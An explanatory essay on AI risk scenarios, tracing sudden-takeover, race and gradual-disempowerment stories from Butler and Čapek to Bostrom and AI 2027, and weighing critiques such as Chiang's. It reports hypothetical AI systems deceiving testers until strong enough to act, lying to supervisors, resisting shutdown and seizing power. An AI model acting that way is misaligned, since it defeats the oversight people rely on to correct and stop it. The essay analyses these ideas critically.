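# How present-day fears, institutions and cultural assumptions shape scenarios of AI risk

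## The common scenarios of AI disaster and the doubts about them

Scenarios of AI risk describe how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to disaster. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters write them to work out which dangers deserve attention before the technology arrives. The most serious ones involve existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

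Scenarios of AI disaster differ in their dates and mechanisms, but a few plots recur in many of them. In the sudden takeover, a machine far more intelligent than people quickly seizes control. In the race, rival firms or states build AI systems faster than they can make them safe. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles.

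Some critics hold that AI disaster scenarios are really about today's anxieties. Others point to the companies and institutes that gain from promoting them, or to the undefended beliefs about intelligence and progress behind them. Defenders reply that a scenario's origin does not show whether it will come true, and that people can check parts of it against events.

### Sudden takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the classic version of the sudden takeover scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* begins with years of ordinary progress. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a military drone fires on civilians, and engineers respond by making the systems smarter. Accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a general-purpose AI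 in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. The AI behaves better as it gets smarter, so the researchers let it out, and it turns on humanity.

Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. A weak AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers has reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to win, because cooperation lets it survive and gain strength. The turn can also happen without a long deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy, which it pursues by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal more reliably.

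A harmless AI and one that is hiding harmful aims until it can act on them would both pass sandbox tests, so passing does not show which kind an AI is. Bostrom sees this as a reason for alarm. A sceptic can reply that it also rules out the most obvious evidence that might have counted against his scenario.

### The ideas that carry the plot

The takeover story depends on a machine becoming powerful quickly. The usual explanation is an intelligence explosion. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces this idea to a 1966 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. An AI system that is good enough at AI research could design a slightly better system, which would also be a better researcher and so find the next improvement sooner. As this loop repeated, capability would rise very fast. The loop speeds up only if the systems improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.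 Otherwise progress slows down, even with machines doing all the research.

*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of Bostrom's sixth chapter for an online reading group, divides an AI takeover into four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main contributor to its own improvement. Third, it prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing its human opponents.

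The story also needs a reason for such a machine to do harm. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out the two theses on which writers in Bostrom's tradition usually rely. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including one people would find pointless or terrible. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. Bostrom's illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without malice, it might kill people to stop them from switching it off or to use their bodies as material.

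These theses are weaker than they can sound. Orthogonality means that bad goals are possible, not that a given training method is likely to produce them. A motive for gaining power also doesn't guarantee success. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Davis pointed out that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, without bringing a corresponding increase in power. Bostrom compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

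### Race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month story about an intelligence explosion during a race between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that write code and then agents that do AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, has these agents multiply the pace of AI research by 4 when AI first surpasses human programmers, by 25 when it surpasses human researchers, and by 2,000 when it reaches superintelligence, ability far beyond that of any human, at the end of 2027.

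The rivalry shapes each decision. China, short of computing power, steals OpenBrain's model, and the theft draws the US government into the project. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's AI develops long-term goals of its own and lies to its supervisors about research that could expose it. When the lie leaks, company leaders and senior defence officials must choose between continuing with this AI and returning to a less capable model. Their evidence is frightening but speculative, China is only a few months behind, and they would lose power by slowing down.

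The story has two endings. In the race ending, development continues, the government puts the AI to work throughout the military, and the AI cites the contest with China whenever it wants a larger role. Once it has enough robots, it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the United States merges its leading projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to a design that keeps the AI's step-by-step reasoning readable, which lets researchers catch its bad intentions early. The project then builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials, and the committee happens to use its power in largely good ways. So even in the more hopeful ending, everyone else depends on how a small group behaves.

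Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about a crisis) and comments from more than 100 people. They called the result one of many possible futures but said they aimed for predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Early in 2026 the group wrote a new scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It kept the race but had two strong competitors trail OpenBrain by only one month, because by then several real companies were close together at the front.

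### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a disaster that requires neither a scheming machine nor a sudden jump in capability. It argues that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people today for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which keeps them responsive to people even when nobody is steering.

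"Gradual Disempowerment" uses the example of a shopper buying coffee. The coffee is there because farmers, transport workers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and shoppers can pay for it because they also do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and the share that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose that income, and with it their influence over what the economy produces. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend the gains on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Firms that keep their workers lose out to competitors that replace them.

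Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while most economic activity serves purposes other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Since the harm comes from competition, better control over each AI would not be enough to prevent it. The argument depends on the premise that institutions respond to people because they need human labour. This is hard to test directly because, as its proponents note, nobody has seen institutions run without that labour.

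In a related argument, Kasirzadeh contrasts the "decisive" risk of an abrupt catastrophe with an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, weaken society until some event triggers an unrecoverable collapse. Her scenario ends in a crash, whereas the economy could boom throughout the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Her account would also connect the debates about extinction and AI ethics, which are usually separate. She notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described his worries about extinction as different from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru. If harms accumulate as Kasirzadeh suggests, the ones that concern Gebru may be an early stage of the catastrophe Hinton fears.

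### From the literature to politics

The idea that AI could threaten human survival reached a mass audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. The Center explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the severest risks seriously.

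The sentence doesn't describe how a disaster would happen, so people who expect a sudden takeover and people who expect a gradual decline could both sign it, which probably helped it spread. It also drew suspicion from the Los Angeles Times, which reported the warning and asked whether it was a marketing ploy in the same headline, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023).

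On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She went on to propose an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate science, and to offer start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, treat the speech as a sign that catastrophic narratives already shape policy. The speech is good evidence that the warning had reached the top of European politics, but weaker evidence that it changed the law, because the EU's AI Act was already before Parliament and von der Leyen was asking members to finish it.

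### Scenario, forecast and imaginary

A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. A forecast is a statement about the future with a date, a probability and a way to tell whether it came true. A loose claim such as "AI will take over AI research" can be made into either one.

- **As a scenario:** In the spring of 2029 a Californian laboratory hands its whole research programme to AI agents. The staff read the weekly summaries for a while and then stop, and by autumn no employee can explain how the newest model works.
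- **As a forecast:** There is a 20% probability that, before 1 January 2030, one of the five AI companies with the highest revenue in 2028 will state in a public report that AI systems chose, wrote and ran every experiment behind a model it released.

The 20% figure is invented. The rule about the five companies and the public report is the resolution criterion, which is fixed in advance and decides whether the forecast came true. The forecasting website Metaculus requires, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, that a question's title and wording match this rule, so that forecasters are scored on the event they meant to predict. The forecast is easy to score, but it leaves out how the handover happens and why it matters. The scenario includes both but is much harder to score. Many readers would call it wrong if the staff kept reading the summaries, but few would if the laboratory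 turned out to be in Texas.

Climate scientists keep scenarios separate from forecasts. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate change, describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods" and reserves forecasts for the outcomes that experts consider most likely. *AI 2027* combines the two. Its footnotes predict, for instance, that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025. That prediction includes a date and a measurable result but no probability.

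A sociotechnical imaginary is broader than a scenario. It is a shared, institutionally supported picture of a future that a technology should bring about or that society should prevent. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit than policy agendas and often tied to state power, because imagined futures help governments justify investment. Jasanoff's definition refers to "desirable futures", but the Harvard programme also discusses dark ones, with Frankenstein as the emblem of technology out of control. Unlike a scenario, which one person can write in a week, an imaginary exists only when many people and some institutions act on it.

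### Three separate claims

Objections to AI scenarios often arrive in a bundle. They become easier to test when each has its own sentence.

- **The projection claim:** AI scenarios restate their authors' fears about present society.
- **The interest claim:** AI scenarios spread because they benefit the institutions that promote them.
- **The assumption claim:** AI scenarios rest on cultural or philosophical premises for which their authors do not argue.

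The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a version of the projection claim when he likened the ruthless AI of these stories to a ruthless company. The question in the Los Angeles Times headline is an example of the interest claim, as is the charge by Bareis and two colleagues that alarming statements bring the people who make them attention, political power and venture capital. The three researchers also support the assumption claim with a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, which found that many treat AI as a human-like rival and pay little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies.

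Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. If an illustrator who fears for her job writes a story about machines that discard people, states and defends every premise, and finds no institution willing to promote it, only the projection claim applies. If a company circulates a contented logician's carefully argued scenario because the regulation it recommends would burden smaller rivals, only the interest claim applies. If a scholar with no particular fears and no sponsor takes for granted that intelligence is a single quantity that machines can increase without limit, only the assumption claim applies. The three may well occur together in practice, since people rarely question a premise that suits their interests or matches their fears, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

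These claims can weaken particular reasons for believing a scenario, but none of them makes it false. A firm that sells flood barriers gains from flood warnings, but the river may still rise. If profitable stories spread best, the number of people who repeat a story is poor evidence for it. If an author would have written the same story whatever AI was like, the author's conviction is poor evidence too. If nobody has argued for a premise, the conclusion lacks support until somebody does, though the premise may still be true.

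A critic who wants to go further has to show that a premise is mistaken. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) attempts this against gradual disempowerment. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and he argues from the history of technology that people organise, resist and change course. But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect resistance to fail, which is that competition removes those who hold back. Whether that reason is good enough depends on how strong the competition is and how well people can coordinate against it, not on Kulveit and colleagues' motives.

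## How stories of dangerous machines have changed since the 1860s

Writers were describing machines that escape human control eighty years before anyone built an electronic computer. Comparing their stories with recent ones helps separate the mechanism of a disaster (the steps by which the machines win) from its period detail (the technology and politics borrowed from the author's own time).

### Successors and servants

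On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about machine evolution, recounts that he had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony. The letter, which appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life. In Butler's account, all machines descend from the lever, and the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Machines evolve through their usefulness to people, as animals do through natural selection. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors by constantly improving their machines.

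Butler's machines gain power over people without attacking them. People want better machines, and every improvement leaves more of them tending the machinery, until they are to the machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to be kind, since they would need people to feed, repair and build them. He then called, with apparent seriousness, for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun.

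Butler's letter is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden takeover, and it relies on a premise much like one Kulveit and colleagues used in 2025. Butler thought machines would have to look after people for as long as the machines needed human labour, which would be until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought that was very far off.

Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), Butler argued the opposite. He called it a mistake to treat machines as living things and to expect their triumph, and described them instead as extra limbs. An umbrella was an organ for keeping dry, and a rich man who could take a steamship whenever he liked had more limbs than a poor man who could not. On this view machines widen the gap between people instead of ruling over them, which is close to what Bareis and colleagues find missing from today's literature on AI. Butler drew on Darwin for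 both pieces, so the great idea of the period did not determine which story he told.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek told the story as a revolt in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). A company called Rossum's Universal Robots manufactures artificial people as cheap labour. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour of serfs. Robots take over industrial work, governments arm them as soldiers, and people stop having children. One of the company's scientists then makes some robots more like humans, and they come to hate their masters. The humans have no defence because robots already do the work and the fighting, and the robots kill everyone except one man.

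*AI takeover*, an encyclopedia article, describes the play as a protest against the rapid growth of technology. The play reflects the politics of its day just as clearly. The Russian Revolution had happened three years earlier, and the robots announce their uprising in a leaflet to the robots of the world, much as the *Communist Manifesto* appeals to workers.

### Machines that follow their instructions

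Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how machines could be dangerous without hating people. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* traces cybernetics, Wiener's science of feedback and control, to his work on a new kind of anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which reviewed past games, changed the weight it gave to factors such as the value of pieces, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

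Wiener argued from this that people may fail to switch a machine off even when they are able to. A learning machine finds strategies that its makers did not foresee, and it works faster than they can follow, so they may not find out in time that they should stop it. He compared the makers to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body.

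Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war, which he thought learning machines might well come to direct. Engineers would have to train such a machine on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could achieve a winning score while sacrificing the country. Wiener then gave a nonpolitical example of the same problem, in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouses with bottles that nobody would buy.

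I. J. Good, whose idea of an intelligence explosion is central to the takeover plot, was more hopeful. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought a machine with the potential of a human baby might cost many times as much, but that moving from that to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. Engineers could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good expected such machines to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with unemployment and overpopulation that the machines themselves had caused.

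He did worry that rival machines might come into conflict, and he wanted a single one under United Nations control. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to merge, and he added the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!"

Good began his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), more gravely, by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He also made the famous remark that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good almost always leave out both the opening and the condition.

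In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that nobody, including its designers, can tamper with it. The computer detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. The machines then merge and rule the world in the name of peace, and the defences meant to protect Colossus from enemies also prevent its makers from stopping it.

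The same episode returns in *AI 2027*. In the ending where the race continues, the American and Chinese AIs bargain with each other and design a common successor, which both governments accept as a guarantee of peace.

### From molecular machines to data centres

After the Cold War, writers had to explain how a computer without missiles could overpower anyone. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI with an internet connection that works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture assembles itself into a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined hidden nanofactories that would release nerve gas or tiny hunting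 robots worldwide at the same moment. Reactor published a passage from Barrat's book that compares a captive AI to a person whose jailers are mice. The AI might offer its jailers the plans for a molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that rebuilds matter atom by atom.

Nanotechnology was widely discussed at the time. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised molecular assemblers in a 1986 book, and the US government had launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. The device also serves the plot, because a takeover requires some way for the machine to act on the physical world without human consent. Čapek gave his robots bodies, Jones gave Colossus missiles, and the AI in *AI 2027* has robots and a bioweapon. Rejecting molecular assemblers therefore removes one means of takeover without refuting the plot, but a defender would need to describe another means that would work.

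*AI 2027* also changed the setting, largely because the industry had changed. Bostrom's story began with a single research group and its sandbox. By 2025 the strongest AI systems depended on enormous data centres, and the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so a story about the industry could hardly leave out electricity, chips and governments. Some of the details that tie the story to its period are therefore accurate descriptions of how people now build AI.

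### What recurs and what changes

Four mechanisms recur in these stories: people hand over important work to machines, the machines' goals clash with human ones, the machines improve themselves, and nobody can switch them off.

| Story | What people hand over | Clash of goals | Self-improvement | Why nobody can switch it off | Period detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Ever more of daily life | None, the machines are kind | No, people improve them | People can no longer live without machines | Darwin's theory of evolution |
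| Čapek, 1920 | Factory work and fighting | Robots hate their masters | No, a scientist alters them | The robots are the workers and the soldiers | Mass production and workers' revolt |
| Wiener, 1960 | Decisions in war | The rules of the war game differ from the national interest | Partly, through learning | The machine is too fast to follow | Push-button nuclear war |
| Good, 1962–66 | Science and advice on policy | Only if the machine is not docile | Yes | People may need the machine to tell them how | Superpower summits and the UN |
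| Jones, 1966 | Nuclear missiles | It keeps the peace by ruling | Yes, it has people build a successor | It can fire the missiles | Missile command |
| Yudkowsky, 2008, and Bostrom, 2014 | Little, the AI wins trust or hires help | The AI is indifferent to people | Yes | It hides its aims until it can win | Molecular machines |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI research, then the military | The AI acquires its own goals in training | Yes | Fear of China, and the AI's lies | Data centres and rivalry with China |

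In all of these stories, people cannot switch the machine off. This is weak evidence that the stories have kept a common core, because a machine that anybody could unplug would not make a story about dangerous machines. The reasons people fail to switch it off have little in common. In Butler they are too comfortable to do it, in Wiener they are too slow, and in Bostrom they are deceived.

The idea of self-improving machines, on which a sudden takeover usually depends, came much later. Neither Butler nor Čapek describes machines that redesign themselves. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to a report that Good wrote in 1959. In a passage from the report, quoted in the collection *Irving John Good*, Good said that the explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines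 the aim of serving people. The modern sudden-takeover scenario therefore dates from about the late 1950s, while the idea of a slow loss of control goes back at least to Butler.

### How far the Cold War shaped the early arguments

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, traces talk of superintelligence to the combination of Cold War strategy and computing in the 1950s. He says the idea of intelligence as pure calculation developed at the RAND Corporation, a think tank where strategists analysed hypothetical nuclear wars. Von Neumann, Good and Wiener had all done military work, but that alone does not show that it shaped their arguments.

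The link to RAND is the weakest part of the case. O'Sullivan's example of a pioneer who inherited RAND's outlook is Alan Turing, who proposed his test of machine intelligence in 1950. But Barrat reports that Turing and Good had already discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, and RAND was founded only after the war. When Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, he cited *Erewhon* (1872), the novel in which Butler had developed his letter about machines. RAND more plausibly contributed the practice of writing scenarios than the idea of a machine takeover.

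John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, also worked on the hydrogen bomb, chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles and joined the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?*, written for the magazine *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side found a countermeasure. He thought a purely passive balance between the two superpowers was unlikely. But he saw the bomb as only the climax of a longer process in which technology had outgrown the earth. In a passage quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he suggested a sequence of small, correct decisions as a safeguard.

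O'Sullivan also credits von Neumann with the idea of machines that improve their own design, based on a recollection by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. But in *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He does not mention machines that improve themselves. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the word famous, also concluded in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intelligence. On this evidence, von Neumann, who helped develop the atomic bomb, contributed a general alarm about technology but not the story of machines taking over.

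Good's case is the best documented. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he worked for British signals intelligence from 1948 to 1959, then for the Admiralty's research laboratory, and from 1962 to 1964 as a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States. He finished the first draft of his paper on ultraintelligent machines in April 1963, and flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the note in which he thanks a woman at IDA for typing it. The note is evidence of where Good was working, but not that his work there gave him the idea.

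*The last invention*, a post on the blog Rough Type, places the first sentence of Good's paper "in the shadow of the bomb", and Good came close to agreeing. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good recalled writing the sentence during the Cold War. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. So by Good's own account, the Cold War was part of the background to his hope, and competition between countries later turned that hope into fear.

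In a 1996 interview that Barrat cites, Good said that studying artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, led him to write his essay on the intelligence explosion. IBM had hired him for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 to look at an early one, the Perceptron, and his 1959 report came out of that subject. Barrat suggests that the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy may also have been on Good's mind. But the 1959 report came before both events, and Good finished the first draft of the later essay before Kennedy was killed.

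Names, like dates, can mislead. Jones's computer shares its name with Colossus, the codebreaking machine that Good used at Bletchley Park. But the British government kept that machine secret until the 1970s, so the shared name is poor evidence that Jones borrowed from it.

Wiener's war work did shape his argument. An anti-aircraft gun has to keep correcting its aim as information about the target comes in, and his warning about switches concerns information that arrives too late. But he did not speak for Cold War institutions, and in 1947 he publicly refused to help a company that was developing guided missiles. He also denied that game-playing machines worked by von Neumann's theory of games, so his case does not fit easily with the view that strategists' mathematics produced the fear of AI. He drew on "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the *Arabian Nights* and a horror story about a monkey's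 paw for his picture of a machine that carries out a wish too literally.

### A surviving argument or a recurring myth

Those borrowings fit the sceptical view that each generation retells an old story about disobedient servants using its own technology. Defenders can reply that a sound argument would also persist while the examples used to illustrate it changed.

Butler had been in a similar dispute a few months before he wrote about machines. In January 1863 an article in the *Press* compared Darwin's theory to a barrel organ, which plays the same few tunes again and again, because Darwin's grandfather and the Renaissance philosopher Giordano Bruno had said something similar. Butler replied under the initials A. M. that earlier versions of a theory don't discredit it, since most great discoveries have had mistaken forerunners. He also distinguished a speculation, which is a glimpse of a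 distant object, from a theory, which comes from looking at the object long and steadily. By that standard his own letter about machines was a speculation.

Recurrence alone is therefore not enough to choose between the two readings. It would help to know whether writers abandon a mechanism when the reasons for it fail. They have done so with resentment, the motive of Čapek's robots. By the 2010s, writers on AI risk were saying that a machine has no reason to share a primate's anger at low status, and they instead described machines that harm people through indifference, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Popular films kept the hostile machine. This difference would be expected if the analysts were answering objections and the filmmakers were trying to please audiences.

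The conflict between human and machine goals has also changed with the technology. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often wrote about goals that programmers explicitly give a machine. In *AI 2027*, the AI acquires harmful goals in training, as one would expect of systems that learn from examples. The move from nanofactories to bioweapons is harder to judge, because it could reflect either progress in biology or what readers worried about after a pandemic.

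A sceptic can reasonably object that if authors replace one mechanism after another and humanity still loses each time, the conclusion may not depend on the mechanisms. Evidence against this would be authors who gave up the conclusion when a mechanism failed. Butler did drop his idea of machine rulers after two years, though he offered both views half in jest. Good moved the other way, from hope to dread.

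Independent discovery would favour the argument about dangerous machines, since people cannot be retelling a story they have never heard. One possible case is the Polish novelist Stanislaw Lem, who worked out ideas about machine intelligence in a 1964 book that had no full English translation until 2014, as *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* notes. But Lem had read Wiener. Another possible case is the forum LessWrong. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor was struck by how much of the forum's discussion of AI risk Wiener had anticipated, which suggests that its members had not taken the points directly from him. They did know Good's work, however, and the main line of influence is clear. Turing and Wiener both named Butler, and Good remarked that science fiction made the point about controlling such machines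 far more often than anyone else did. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Anyone who looks for earlier stories like *AI 2027* will find them, because the search leaves out stories that do not resemble it. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an essay on computers in science fiction, judged that stories in which technology leads humanity to extinction did not seem to be the majority. A fairer comparison would take every machine story and prediction from a given decade, including the cheerful ones, and ask readers who do not know the purpose to record the mechanisms in each. If delegation and runaway improvement appeared about as often in the happy stories as in the disaster stories, they would look more like common beliefs about machines than like parts of a disaster myth.

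The most direct evidence for an argument about dangerous machines would be a real machine behaving as the argument describes, rather than a story in which the writer decides what happens. In 1960 Wiener could point to a program that outplayed the man who wrote it, but his war computer was a prediction. Good had only an argument for an intelligence explosion.

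## Does resemblance to a present fear count against a scenario?

Critics who call a scenario a projection usually rely on a resemblance. They notice that the machine in it behaves like something people already dislike, such as a greedy company, and conclude that the scenario is really about the company. This leaves open whether the dislike produced the scenario and, if it did, whether that makes the scenario any less likely to come true.

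### Chiang's self-portrait argument

Ted Chiang argued from resemblance in an essay for BuzzFeed News. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from an example by the entrepreneur Elon Musk. An AI has the job of picking strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and in the end it destroys civilisation so that it can cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this sounds absurd to most people and asks why so many technologists take it seriously. His answer has four steps:

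1. The superintelligence that these technologists fear pursues one goal without restraint.
2. Companies under unchecked capitalism do the same.
3. The technologists who voice the fear come from such companies.
4. So the fear is a self-portrait. They have unconsciously given a machine their own companies' behaviour.

Most of Chiang's essay supports the comparison between AI and companies. It cites Facebook's early motto, "Move fast and break things", and Uber, which was short of drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang also compares the lack of outside control. When people ask why anyone would give an AI so much freedom, they are told that an off switch would be no use. This reminds Chiang of the libertarianism of Silicon Valley, where entrepreneurs ask who is going to stop them.

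Chiang also discusses insight, the psychologists' term for a person's ability to recognise their own condition. He used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he decided that corporations were already like this. The people who run them are capable of insight, but the market does not reward them for using it.

Chiang concludes that the technologists' fears are "probably genuine". He considers the idea that firms such as Facebook spread the fear to distract the public from their own conduct, but rejects it because Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, was complacent about AI. The interest claim covers whether institutions gain from the fear in other ways.

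The four steps lead only to a conclusion about where the fear comes from. To cast doubt on the danger, Chiang needs a fifth step, that a fear with this origin is no guide to what machines will do. He takes this step quickly, writing that the doomsayers' sincerity does not mean their fears reflect a real threat, and that the fears instead reflect an inability to see moderation as a virtue.

### Alexander's reply

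Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied a month later in his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that superintelligent AI and modern companies have something in common, but objected to using the likeness as evidence that AI is harmless. He pointed out that people call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody has offered the budget as a reason to doubt that black holes exist.

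Alexander then showed how easily anyone can find such parallels by offering mock explanations of scientific discoveries. Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar whose fame helped science departments take resources from the humanities. Watson and Crick imagined a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair. Alexander, a practising psychiatrist, also had a more serious reason for caution. He had seen amateur therapists tell a patient who feared that her husband hated their children that she was projecting her own hatred. The husband turned out to be abusing the children.

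The jokes damage Chiang's argument less than they seem to, because Einstein's fame and a collapsed star are connected by little more than a pun, whereas the strawberry-picking AI and a ruthless company share a structure. Alexander himself describes companies, evolution and future AI as optimisation processes, systems that push towards one measure, such as profit for companies or reproduction for evolution, and neglect whatever that measure leaves out. He compares Chiang's reasoning to noticing that a fusion power plant would resemble a star and inferring that nobody will build one.

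That comparison makes the resemblance count in favour of the scenario. Chiang had doubted that a very intelligent system would pursue a goal without stopping to ask whether it was worthwhile. But he describes companies, which are full of intelligent people, as doing exactly this. If the insight of the people in a company does not restrain it, it is not obvious that intelligence would restrain a machine.

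The resemblance to companies makes it more plausible that an AI would ignore human interests, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Companies have done a great deal of harm without wiping out humanity, partly because they need workers and customers and are constrained by courts, competitors and governments. Nobody can restrain the AI in the strawberry story.

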